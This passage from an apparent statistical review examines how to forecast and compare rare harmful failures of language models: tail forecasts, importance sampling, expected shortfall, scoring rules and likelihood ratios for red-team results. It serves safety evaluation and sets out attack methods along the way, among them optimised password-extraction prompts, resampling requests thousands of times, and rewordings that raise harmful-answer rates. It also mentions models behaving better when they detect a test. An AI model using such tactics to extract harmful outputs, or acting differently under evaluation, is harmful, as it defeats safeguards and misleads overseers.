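The occupancy term covers a more serious problem, which is that the test can miss a rare kind of query entirely. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that gives it a p of 50%. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the forecast would still be 1.7%, because it would be based only on ordinary queries. Distracted drivers caused the same problem in the intersection example.

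If kinds of query like this make up a fraction ε of all queries, the chance that a test of m queries misses them and a deployment of n includes them is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

This is large whenever 1/ε lies well above m and well below n. Better statistics cannot solve the problem, because the risks on ordinary queries may be unrelated to the risk on unusual ones. A test of 30,000 queries would have a 95% chance of including the trick at least once, but a single score from the trick among the ten would distort the line. To include the trick ten times on average, the test would need 100,000 queries, as many as the deployment.

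The main test by Jones and colleagues probably made this problem less likely than it is in real use. For each question, one model wrote all the queries from the same instruction, and the researchers drew both the test and deployment sets from that batch. Real attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

Schwarzer and Niekum built two experiments in which the test usually lacks the dangerous kind of prompt. In the first, a password game, a small language model has instructions never to reveal a password. Most prompts are ordinary attempts to extract it, but about 0.3% contain text that a computer search has optimised to make the model reveal it. The test has 44 prompts and the deployment set has 891.

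The second experiment uses a simulated agent that must cross a grid without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the grids are full of traps and the rest have none. With 96 grids in the test and 1,920 in deployment, there is roughly an 82% chance that trapped grids appear only in deployment. The risk score is how far the agent's result falls short of the best possible one.

The researchers trained the model to make the forecast more accurate, rather than improving the forecaster. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, measured the forecast error, and adjusted the model to reduce it. Failures could also become more predictable if the model failed more often, so they blocked adjustments that reduced the error by raising the risk of failure on a task.

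In the password game, this divided the squared forecast error by about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly 8. Training the model in the ordinary way to reduce risk, or correcting the forecast statistically without retraining, divided the squared error by less than 6. The new training lowered the worst-case risk about as much as the ordinary training did, but changed the model's replies to everyday prompts far less.

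In the grid experiment, the new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to improve the agent's performance. After statistical correction, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

These results are encouraging, but the final evaluation used the same types of attack and trap as the training sets, including the rare ones, with new passwords and grids. The experiments therefore show that developers can make known kinds of rare failure more predictable, but they do not test whether the training would help with an attack that nobody has thought of.

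### Real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. They took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

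In one example, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. This example was chosen to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts had larger underestimates. A gentler form of the training reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3 across the 40 sets.

An earlier version of their paper found more varied errors. It used five scores from WildChat, with tests of 5,000 prompts and deployment sets of 50,000. In the table, an error of 1 equals the amount the score rises when log n rises by 1. If the tail were perfectly straight, the rank term alone would give an error of +0.8.

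| Score | Average forecast error |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | +2.5 |
| Length of reply | +1.9 |
| Improbability of the reply, per token (piece of text) | +0.8 |
| Probability of an offensive first word | +0.4 |
| Improbability of the whole reply | −0.7 |

The forecasts for toxicity and length were probably too high because these scores approach a ceiling while the line keeps rising. The offensive-word forecasts were slightly too high here but too low in the later study, which used a smaller test and fitted the line to 50 scores instead of ten. The direction of the error may therefore depend on these details as well as on the kind of failure. A developer cannot assume the forecast will err on the safe side, even though it does so on average when the tail is straight.

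### Comparing two safeguards

Suppose a developer tests two safeguards on the same model. With safeguard A, the model has the risks from the worked example. With safeguard B, the 1-in-1,000 query has a p of 0.1%, and −log p shrinks by only a tenth at each tenfold step.

| One query in | p under safeguard A | p under safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.20% |
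| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.37% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 2.5% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, A's riskiest query is about ten times safer than B's. At 100,000 queries it is more than four times as dangerous. Setting the two forecasts equal gives the point where they cross:

log n = (a_A b_B − a_B b_A)/(a_B − a_A),

which is about 9,100 queries here, with a_B = −21.9 and b_B = −49.1. A is the better choice for a small trial and B for a large public release. Whenever the fitted lines cross between the size of the test and the size of the deployment, the safeguard that looks safer in testing is the worse one at scale.

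Finding a crossing from real test data is much harder. The bias towards high forecasts is larger when scores rise faster, so it does not cancel out in the comparison. In this example, the bias measured in scores is nearly four times as large for A as for B, which makes A look even worse than it is. In other cases, it could suggest a crossing where there is none.

A standard deviation of 3 units of log n amounts to about 0.5 in A's score, and the scatter would be larger at 100 times the size of the test. The true scores at 100,000 queries are −1.41 for A and −1.72 for B, a gap of only 0.31, so one test of 1,000 queries per safeguard could easily put the safeguards in the wrong order.

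When Jones and colleagues averaged forecasts from many test sets, the error for the share of queries above a threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.38 on their logarithmic scale. But they drew 1,000 test sets for each substance from a pool of 100,000 queries. A developer with that many queries could directly measure the risk at 100,000 queries, so averaging would be useful mainly for forecasting larger deployments.

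Their closest test of a practical comparison involved two attackers rather than two safeguards. A tester with a fixed budget could buy many queries from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and wanted to find the single most dangerous query. In one case, Sonnet's queries were riskier and their risk also rose faster, but the forecast correctly favoured buying ten times as many queries from Haiku.

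Across 223 settings, choices based on the forecast were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true risks differed more than 100-fold. This suggests that the method can detect large differences between safeguards but is not reliable for close comparisons.

Even a large difference can be misleading if the elicitation probabilities are imprecise, because sampling noise can create false differences in tail shape. Comparisons can also mislead when the test misses a rare kind of query. Suppose one safeguard blocks common attacks but not the 1-in-10,000 trick, while another blocks the trick but does little about common attacks. A typical test of 1,000 queries and the line fitted to it would both favour the first safeguard. But with that safeguard, a deployment of 100,000 queries would still include about ten that use the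 trick, each with a 50% chance of success.

Testing each known kind of attack separately would reveal this difference, and the developer could then weight the results by how often each kind occurs. For unknown kinds, Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive after release. Updating can reveal a new kind of attack while it is still uncommon, but the developer may first learn of it from a successful attack.

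## Ranking language models by their worst outputs

The ranking of two models, like that of two safeguards, can reverse when rarer outputs are counted. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, in plain wording that made no attempt to get round their safety training. When the models answered each request once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to five requests (1.6%). The researchers then sampled 10,000 answers to every request and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer. Up to about 1,000 answers per request, Llama had failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but after 10,000 it had failed on 74.0% of them and Qwen on 63.9%.

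The choice of requests is unlikely to explain the gap between Llama and Qwen with 10,000 answers, which has a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 percentage points. They were the only pair of models whose order changed, and they had been level with one answer, so the larger test did not reverse a clear difference. The other nine pairs kept the same order. The other three models ranged from 0.3% to 16.6% with one answer and from 17.9% to 99.5% with 10,000.

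*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly reports that models that look alike on a shallow test differ more when testers repeat each prompt many times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which uses the same stress test, describes the change in the models' ranking as systematic.

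### Failing on more requests or failing more often

The share of requests on which a model fails at least once is a poor measure of how much harm it does. Suppose we test two models on 100 requests. Model A has an elicitation probability of 10% on ten requests and zero on the rest, while model B has 0.1% on fifty requests and zero on the rest. After 10,000 answers to each request, A has failed on ten requests and B on all fifty, but A has given about 10,000 harmful answers and B only about 500. A is worse if most users ask once, but B is worse against an attacker who can resend a request thousands of times and recognise a useful reply, because the attacker will eventually succeed on more requests. Llama and Qwen may differ in the same way, but their shares alone are not enough to tell whether they do.

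Sampling so many answers also magnifies mistakes by the judge, the language model that labels answers as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, then sampling 10,000 harmless answers to each request will produce a false alarm on 63% of requests, which is nearly as high as Qwen's failure rate. The judge cannot have been that unreliable for every model, since Olmo-3-7B failed on only 17.9% of requests, which limits the false-alarm rate on its answers to about 1 in 50,000. But models word their refusals differently, and the judge may mislabel one model's refusals more often than another's. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 requests and found incoherent text containing words related to the request, so a count of "at least one harmful answer" may include useless replies.

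The wording of a request also matters. Angell and colleagues tried 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, and one raised Llama's elicitation probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. Its middle rows come from a subset of 100 requests.

| Answers per request | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 100, original wording | 11% | 17% |
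| 100, riskiest of 25 rewordings | 61% | 64% |
| 10,000, original wording | 74.0% | 63.9% |

With only 100 requests, neither gap in the middle rows is clear evidence of a difference. Still, a tester who tried a few rewordings 100 times each would probably call the two models equally unsafe, while one who repeated the original wording 10,000 times would prefer Qwen.

### Importance sampling

To find out how often a model fails on each request, testers have to estimate that request's elicitation probability. Direct sampling can take many answers, because if a model fails on a request once in 10,000 answers, there is a 95% chance that 500 answers will include no failures. Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it draws them from a different model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the model under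 test that complies with harmful requests more readily.

The estimate from k answers is

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × M(xᵢ)/A(xᵢ),

where h(x) is 1 if the judge labels answer x harmful and 0 otherwise. M(x) is the probability that the original model gives exactly that answer, and A(x) is the probability that the altered copy does.

Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 answers and the copy fails half the time, giving the same harmful answers in the same proportions. Each harmful answer is then 5,000 times as common in the copy, so the estimate gives it a weight of 1/5,000. If 250 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, the estimated failure rate of the original is (250/500) × (1/5,000), or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is under 5% of the estimate. Sampling the original directly would take about five million answers to be as precise.

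Real copies change the proportions, so they reduce the number of samples needed by less. Angell and colleagues matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, and its advantage was greatest when the fault was rare.

The ratio M/A can also be heavy tailed. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the copy gives only once in a million answers. A sample of 500 answers from the copy will almost certainly miss that kind, and the estimate will be about half the true value. About one sample in 2,000 will include it, and the estimate from that sample will be about 1,000 times too high. As with the test of chatbot B, the estimates are correct on average even though almost every individual estimate is wrong.

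Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing a copy that is not too different from the original. They also checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, and most of them agreed. But the check left out requests for which direct sampling had found no failures, so it could not confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models. The researchers applied it only to single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

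### Ranking by expected shortfall

Ranking models by how bad their failures are, not just how likely, requires a severity score for every answer and a way to summarise the worst scores. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) argued for summarising the worst scores with expected shortfall. They combined eight automatic quality measures into one score per answer, where lower is worse, and compared models on about 5,000 answers.

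The ranking uses second-order stochastic dominance. One model dominates another if its expected shortfall is at least as good at every level, from the worst small fraction of answers up to all of them. Anyone who prefers higher scores and is averse to risk would then choose the dominant model. This condition is easier to satisfy than the first-order dominance discussed for measures C and D, which requires every quantile to be at least as good.

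Expected shortfall over the worst 100% of answers is the mean, so a dominant model cannot have the worse mean. Looking at the tail can therefore reverse a ranking by means only when neither model dominates. For those pairs, Nitsure and colleagues plot the two models' cumulative quantiles and measure how much of the squared gap between the curves comes from where each model is ahead. They average this measure for each model over all the other models and rank the models by their averages.

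The main example is Google's Flan-T5, which placed close to last on the tail-based ranking but sixth by mean win rate, a common measure of how often a model beats its rivals. A win rate ignores the size of each win. A model that beats its rival by 1 point on 90 prompts and loses by 50 points on 10 has a win rate of 90%, but its mean score is 4.1 points lower. The example is a good argument against win rates, but ranking by the ordinary mean might also have placed Flan-T5 low.

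*SHARP* scored 11 models on 901 prompts about sensitive social subjects and reported each model's mean risk and its average risk over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45 prompts). Both measures rank the models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are almost level on both, swap places. *SHARP* argues that the tail separates models more than the mean does. This is true of absolute differences, but relative differences are larger for the mean. The highest mean is nearly 14 times the lowest, while the highest tail average is five times the lowest.

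*SHARP* recommends sorting models into risk tiers because its intervals for neighbouring models overlap. Other studies support that advice. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. On average, two wordings ordered fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models differently, and most reversals involved models in the middle. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different combinations of test and judge. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, while the middle ranks were the most sensitive to the method. If a tail measure swaps two neighbours in the middle of a ranking, the change may be no larger than one caused by rewording the judge's instructions.

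### Does the shape of the tail add anything?

Two models could have the same mean and expected shortfall but different values of ξ. The one with the higher ξ would be more dangerous beyond the range of the test. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) looked for such a pair among four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed 30,000 sentence openings from a standard toxicity test, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1.

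Zhou preregistered the study, fixing the rules for a positive result before the full run. Two models would count as different in tail shape only if they met all of these conditions:

- The 95% intervals for the differences in mean and in expected shortfall (over the worst 10%) lay within narrow limits around zero.
- Each model had at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- The generalised Pareto distribution fitted those scores.
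- Neither estimate of ξ changed by 0.05 or more when the threshold moved by two percentage points.
- The two estimates of ξ differed by more than 0.10, and their intervals did not overlap.

The first condition is stricter than finding no significant difference, which could simply mean that the sample was too small to detect one.

No pair met every condition, but three results could have been mistaken for discoveries. One came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which compared Qwen2.5-3B with the same model after Zhou added random noise to its inputs. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

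A sample-size formula could have predicted this. As in crash forecasting, ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold (exceedances). For the difference between two models it is about (1 + ξ)√(2/n), so detecting a true difference Δ with 80% power at the 5% level requires

n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

For Δ = 0.10 and ξ near zero, this is about 1,570 exceedances per model, which requires 31,400 prompts if the threshold keeps the top 5% of scores. Halving Δ to 0.05 raises the number of prompts to 125,600. A heavier tail also requires more data. At ξ = 0.9, a difference of 0.10 would take about 113,000 prompts to detect. The pilot had 100 exceedances, so its difference of 0.28 was only slightly larger than one standard error.

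Even these sample sizes are too small for Zhou's own rules, which also require the intervals not to overlap. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances per model, the rules detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time, but a difference of 0.10 only about 46%.

The toxicity score produced another false positive. It cannot exceed 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail, yet at a threshold of 95% the four models had estimates of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would normally indicate a tail about as heavy as that of earthquake losses. Most completions scored close to zero and a few scored close to 1, so the scores spread out rapidly above the threshold and then stopped at 1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the fit for three of the four models. At a threshold of 99%, where many of Mistral-Nemo's scores were clustered near 1, its estimate of ξ fell to −1.

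The ceiling also hides differences in severity. Three of Mistral-Nemo's completions had scores within 0.003 of each other, although one was a fictional threat of violence, one was a rant about football and one was a quoted argument.

Zhou removed the ceiling by converting each score s to its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)). The estimates of ξ then lay between −0.18 and 0, and the distribution fitted all four models. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light. This is right for the classifier's log-odds, but does not show that harm has a light tail, because ξ depends on the scale. Taking logarithms, for example, turns any Pareto tail into an exponential one. If harm doubled with each one-point rise in log-odds, an exponential tail in the log-odds would be a Pareto tail in harm.

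The remaining false positive appeared at the 97% threshold, where the estimates for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and met every condition except stability. No pair passed at four other thresholds between 95% and 99%, so an analyst who reported only the 97% threshold would have reported a false positive.

Zhou chose the 99% threshold for the final comparison after seeing that the distribution fitted all four models there. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B matched on both mean and expected shortfall, and their estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. But the top 1% of 30,000 scores is only 300, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's rules require. The formula implies that a sample of 300 exceedances is only enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.23 or more. The study strongly supports the claim that tail shapes are easy to misread, but it is weak evidence that Qwen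 and Llama-3.1-8B have the same tail shape.

Zhou concludes that expected shortfall is the appropriate measure for this test, which supports Nitsure and colleagues over ranking models by ξ. Zhou's result does not show that expected shortfall is better than the mean, because Mistral-Nemo, the only model that clearly differed from the others, was worse on both measures.

### Rewarding those who always predict disaster

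Comparing models beyond the range of a test requires a forecast, such as the straight-line tail forecast, and so a way to choose between forecasting methods. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging methods only on the cases where something terrible happened favours bad forecasters.

A simulation generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. A second forecaster always gives the long-run average, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The table shows the three forecasters' mean squared errors.

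| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the least accurate overall but the most accurate on extreme outcomes. Unpredictable bad luck contributes a lot to most extreme outcomes, so even the perfect forecast is usually too low for them. The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.1. For an outcome of that size, the perfect forecast is typically about 0.7 and the extremist's is about 3.2, which is slightly closer. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicts most disasters.

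The general proof uses the idea of a proper scoring rule, a system of penalties under which forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that outcomes y have density g(y). An evaluator takes a proper penalty S(f, y) for reporting density f and multiplies it by a weight w(y), which is 1 for disasters and 0 otherwise. The forecaster's expected penalty is

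∫ w(y) g(y) S(f, y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the penalty the forecaster would expect if outcomes had a density proportional to w(y)g(y). Because S is proper, the forecaster does best by reporting that density, which gives a disaster a probability of 100%. A safety tester who puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1% therefore does best by announcing 100% if their employer will check the forecast only after a catastrophe.

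The remedy is to attach the weight to levels of severity and still count every case. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score does this with the penalty

∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if it was and 0 if it was not. With a weight only on levels above the 95% quantile, a forecaster who wrongly predicts a disaster still pays for it. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster then scored 0.018, the long-run average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The order is correct again, but the best two are now hard to tell apart.

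Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores are often no better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecast is right. In one simulation, the ordinary logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave the actual outcome) was much more powerful at extreme thresholds. The difference between two forecasts' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test is better than a likelihood-ratio test at choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. This advantage is guaranteed only when one of the two forecasts is exactly right.

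These remedies need a forecast of the whole distribution. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, extends the idea to forecasts of a single number by splitting the squared error at a threshold, such as 20 mm of rain. If the forecast is 30 mm and 10 mm falls, the squared error is 400, of which 300 belongs to the region above 20 mm and 100 to the region below. If the forecast is 12 mm and 26 mm falls, the squared error is 196, of which 36 belongs to the upper region. An evaluator can compare forecasters on the upper part alone, and forecasters still do best by reporting their true expected value.

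Taggart also shows that choosing cases by the forecast can be as risky as choosing them by the outcome. If an agency assesses only hours when either of two systems predicts at least 20 mm, the operators of one system can forecast exactly 20 mm to include any hour in which they expect to beat the other. Safety teams would create the same opportunity if they compared two risk forecasts only on models that either had flagged as dangerous.

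### Why scores cannot identify the tail

Proper scoring rules remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they cannot identify the true tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a forecast with a completely wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to perfect.

Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. Consider a forecast that mixes them, giving weight λ to F and 1 − λ to G. However small λ is, F dominates far enough out, so the mixture has the tail exponent of F. But the mixture's expected penalty is hardly worse than that of the true forecast G. If outcomes really came from the mixture, a proper rule would have to score the mixture forecast at least as well as G. Whatever the mixture forecast loses to G on outcomes from G, it must therefore win back on outcomes from F, which are only a share λ of the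 total. Its loss is at most

λD/(1 − λ),

where D is the most that any forecast can gain over G when outcomes come from F. The limit shrinks to zero with λ, while the tail exponent of the mixture stays the same. Bahadur and Savage's theorem about means depends on a similar trick.

Evaluators cannot avoid this by asking forecasters for ξ alone, because no scoring rule can always make the true ξ the single best answer. Suppose one did, and take one distribution with ξ = 0.5 and another with ξ = 1. The answer 0.5 has the better expected score on the first, and the answer 1 has the better expected score on the second. As we mix more of the second into the first, the gap between these scores changes steadily, so the two answers tie at some mixture. But every such mixture has ξ = 1, so the answer 1 should score better there, which contradicts the tie.

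Expected shortfall is easier to assess than ξ. It has no proper scoring rule of its own, but evaluators can score it if forecasters also report the quantile where the tail begins. This is another reason to prefer it for ranking models, at least when the mean is finite.

### Checking how often and how far

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that using several scoring rules together does not solve the problem either. They propose checking directly whether forecasts of extreme events are reliable. For a high threshold t, an evaluator first compares the number of outcomes above t with the number the forecasts implied. To check whether those outcomes exceeded t by as much as the forecasts implied, the evaluator then calculates, for each one, the forecast probability of a smaller excess, given that the outcome passed t. If the forecasts are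 right, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Both checks are necessary. A forecast can have the right distribution of excesses but predict ten times too few of them. It can also predict the right number of extreme events on average but underestimate their size because the forecaster does not know when conditions are dangerous.

A developer could check the straight-line forecast this way. Suppose the forecast implies that 20 of 100,000 new queries will have an elicitation probability above 1%, but the developer finds 60. The forecast has then underestimated the frequency threefold, even if those 60 probabilities are distributed above 1% as it implied. If the developer instead finds 20 but most are above 30%, the forecast has the right frequency, but the true relationship isn't a straight line. A single score would combine these two errors, which need different corrections.

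The formal definition concerns the limit as t approaches the largest possible outcome, but in practice the developer has to use a threshold low enough that enough outcomes exceed it to count. With 20 outcomes above the threshold, the exact 95% interval for the true average count is 12 to 31, so the developer could detect a threefold error in frequency but not a 30% error.

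## Clean results and single failures in red-team tests

Many safety tests produce too few failures to fit a tail or score a forecast. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and often report that nobody succeeded, that someone succeeded once, or how many hours it took to succeed. Developers cite such results as evidence that one safeguard is better than another. A likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

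### What a clean sheet is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates these ratios for tests with a fixed list of prompts. Kaur works at APIsec, a security company. Suppose a model does harm in reply to either 1 in 1,000 test prompts or 1 in 2,000, and a tester wants to know which. If the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, that chance is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is

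[(1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77.

The chance of exactly one failure is np(1 − p)^(n−1), which is 31% at the higher rate and 20% at the lower one, a ratio of 1.54. Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by the ratio for the observed result gives the updated odds. Neither result should change anyone's estimate much. A tester who started with even odds should put the chance of the higher rate at 44% after a clean result and 61% after one failure.

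Let p be the higher rate and rp the lower one. For rare harms, the ratio for a clean sheet is about e^(−np(1−r)), and the ratio for one failure is about 1/r times that. The two results carry equal evidence, in opposite directions, when

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

With 520 prompts and r = 1/2, this rate is 0.00133. The table shows the ratios for rates below and above it. Values below 1 favour the lower rate.

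| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | Ratio for no failures in 520 | Ratio for one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.133% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

As harm gets rarer, a test with no failures becomes useless for comparing the two models, because both would almost certainly pass. A single failure is stronger evidence, but its likelihood ratio never exceeds 2, because the worse model is only twice as likely to fail on any prompt.

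At the 1% harm rate at the top of the table, the worse model would average 5.2 failures and the safer one 2.6, so even a single failure favours the safer model. A clean result also favours it, and Kaur correctly says in the introduction that, at this rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure.

A failure can be much stronger evidence about a different question, whether the model can produce a harmful output at all. If a test always finds the output in a model that can produce it, and wrongly reports finding it in 1% of models that can't, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. Kaur warns against comparing that figure with the ratio for a clean result, because one concerns what the model can do and the other how often it does it.

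### How many clean prompts would be enough

To multiply the odds by a factor τ or less, a clean test needs about

n = −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

prompts. Halving the odds of a 1% harm rate, compared with 0.5%, takes 138 prompts. The number rises to 1,386 at a rate of 0.1% and 13,862 at 0.01%. Below a rate of about 0.000014, or 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds.

Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical limit. Automated testers can exceed it. Angell and colleagues sampled about three million answers from each model, but those answers came from only 313 requests, and we learn little about the risk from other requests by repeating the same one.

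The value of τ should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, a developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1/L. Starting from even odds with L = 100, the developer needs τ = 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, which is feasible, but 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

A developer can make a small test more informative by counting milder outputs as failures, since this raises p. As Kaur points out, the limit applies to whatever rate the scoring rule produces. But the test then measures a different event, and a safeguard that reduces mild failures may not reduce the worst ones, as near misses on the roads showed.

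### One failure against none

Suppose two safeguards each face the same 520 prompts. Safeguard A never fails and safeguard B fails once. If one safeguard has twice the failure rate of the other, these results favor B being the worse one by a likelihood ratio of 2. This is the ratio for B's single failure divided by the ratio for A's lack of failures, or 1.54/0.77.

That answer hardly depends on the number of prompts. With a million prompts per safeguard, one failure against none would still give a ratio of about 2, because the extra clean prompts count equally in favour of both. If we instead compare "B is worse" with "the safeguards are equal", the ratio cannot exceed 2 however bad B is, because if the safeguards were equal, there would still be a 50% chance that the only failure was B's.

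An exact 95% interval for the ratio of B's failure rate to A's runs from 1/39 to infinity. At a ratio of 1/39, the single failure would have had only a 2.5% chance of occurring in B rather than A. The test is therefore compatible with B being 39 times safer than A.

The difference between the safeguards is not statistically significant, but a developer could not claim from this that they are equally safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence testing for such claims. As in Zhou's study, the interval for the difference must lie within limits set beforehand, which is impossible for an interval with no upper bound.

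### Attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones

The harm rate in a red-team test depends on the attack as well as the model. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is q₁/q₀ for one success and [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n for n independent attacks that all fail.

Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for expert attackers. If their campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single campaign that fails to break the model divides the odds that it is unsafe by 9. Getting the same evidence from a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts with no failures, at failure rates of 0.001 per prompt for unsafe models and 0.0005 for acceptable ones.

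If the campaign instead breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns in a row divide the odds that the model is unsafe by only 7.6, and a success multiplies them by just 1.06. If it breaks 90% of both, the result provides no evidence. All three campaigns succeed equally often against unsafe models, so a developer who reports only that success rate omits the rate against acceptable models, which readers need to judge how much evidence the test provides.

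Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, by running the same campaign against a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If the model under test behaves better when it detects a test, a control can also mislead, and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

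A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because an expert chooses each prompt based on the last reply. Counting a hundred such prompts as a hundred independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour. An independent repeat requires starting over with a different tester or random seed.

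### When attack success rates can be compared

Researchers usually summarize a red-team test by its attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. For a comparison to be valid, they argue, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

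One of their examples compares two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation succeeded 89% of the time, and an older attack called GCG succeeded 31% of the time. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG drew only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies will include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. The gap may reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the attack.

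Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings that control how random the replies are. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with randomness.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that under one setting, 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, while under another, every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try. Both settings have a 20% success rate for one reply. For the best of 49 replies, the first setting's rate is still 20%, but the second's is almost 100%. Which figure matters again depends on how often an attacker can ask.

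A large comparison of 17 attacks had a similar problem. Each attack got about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline, which was just the plain request, got only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with sampling set to be very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best attack had reached 88% and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage probably came from repetition.

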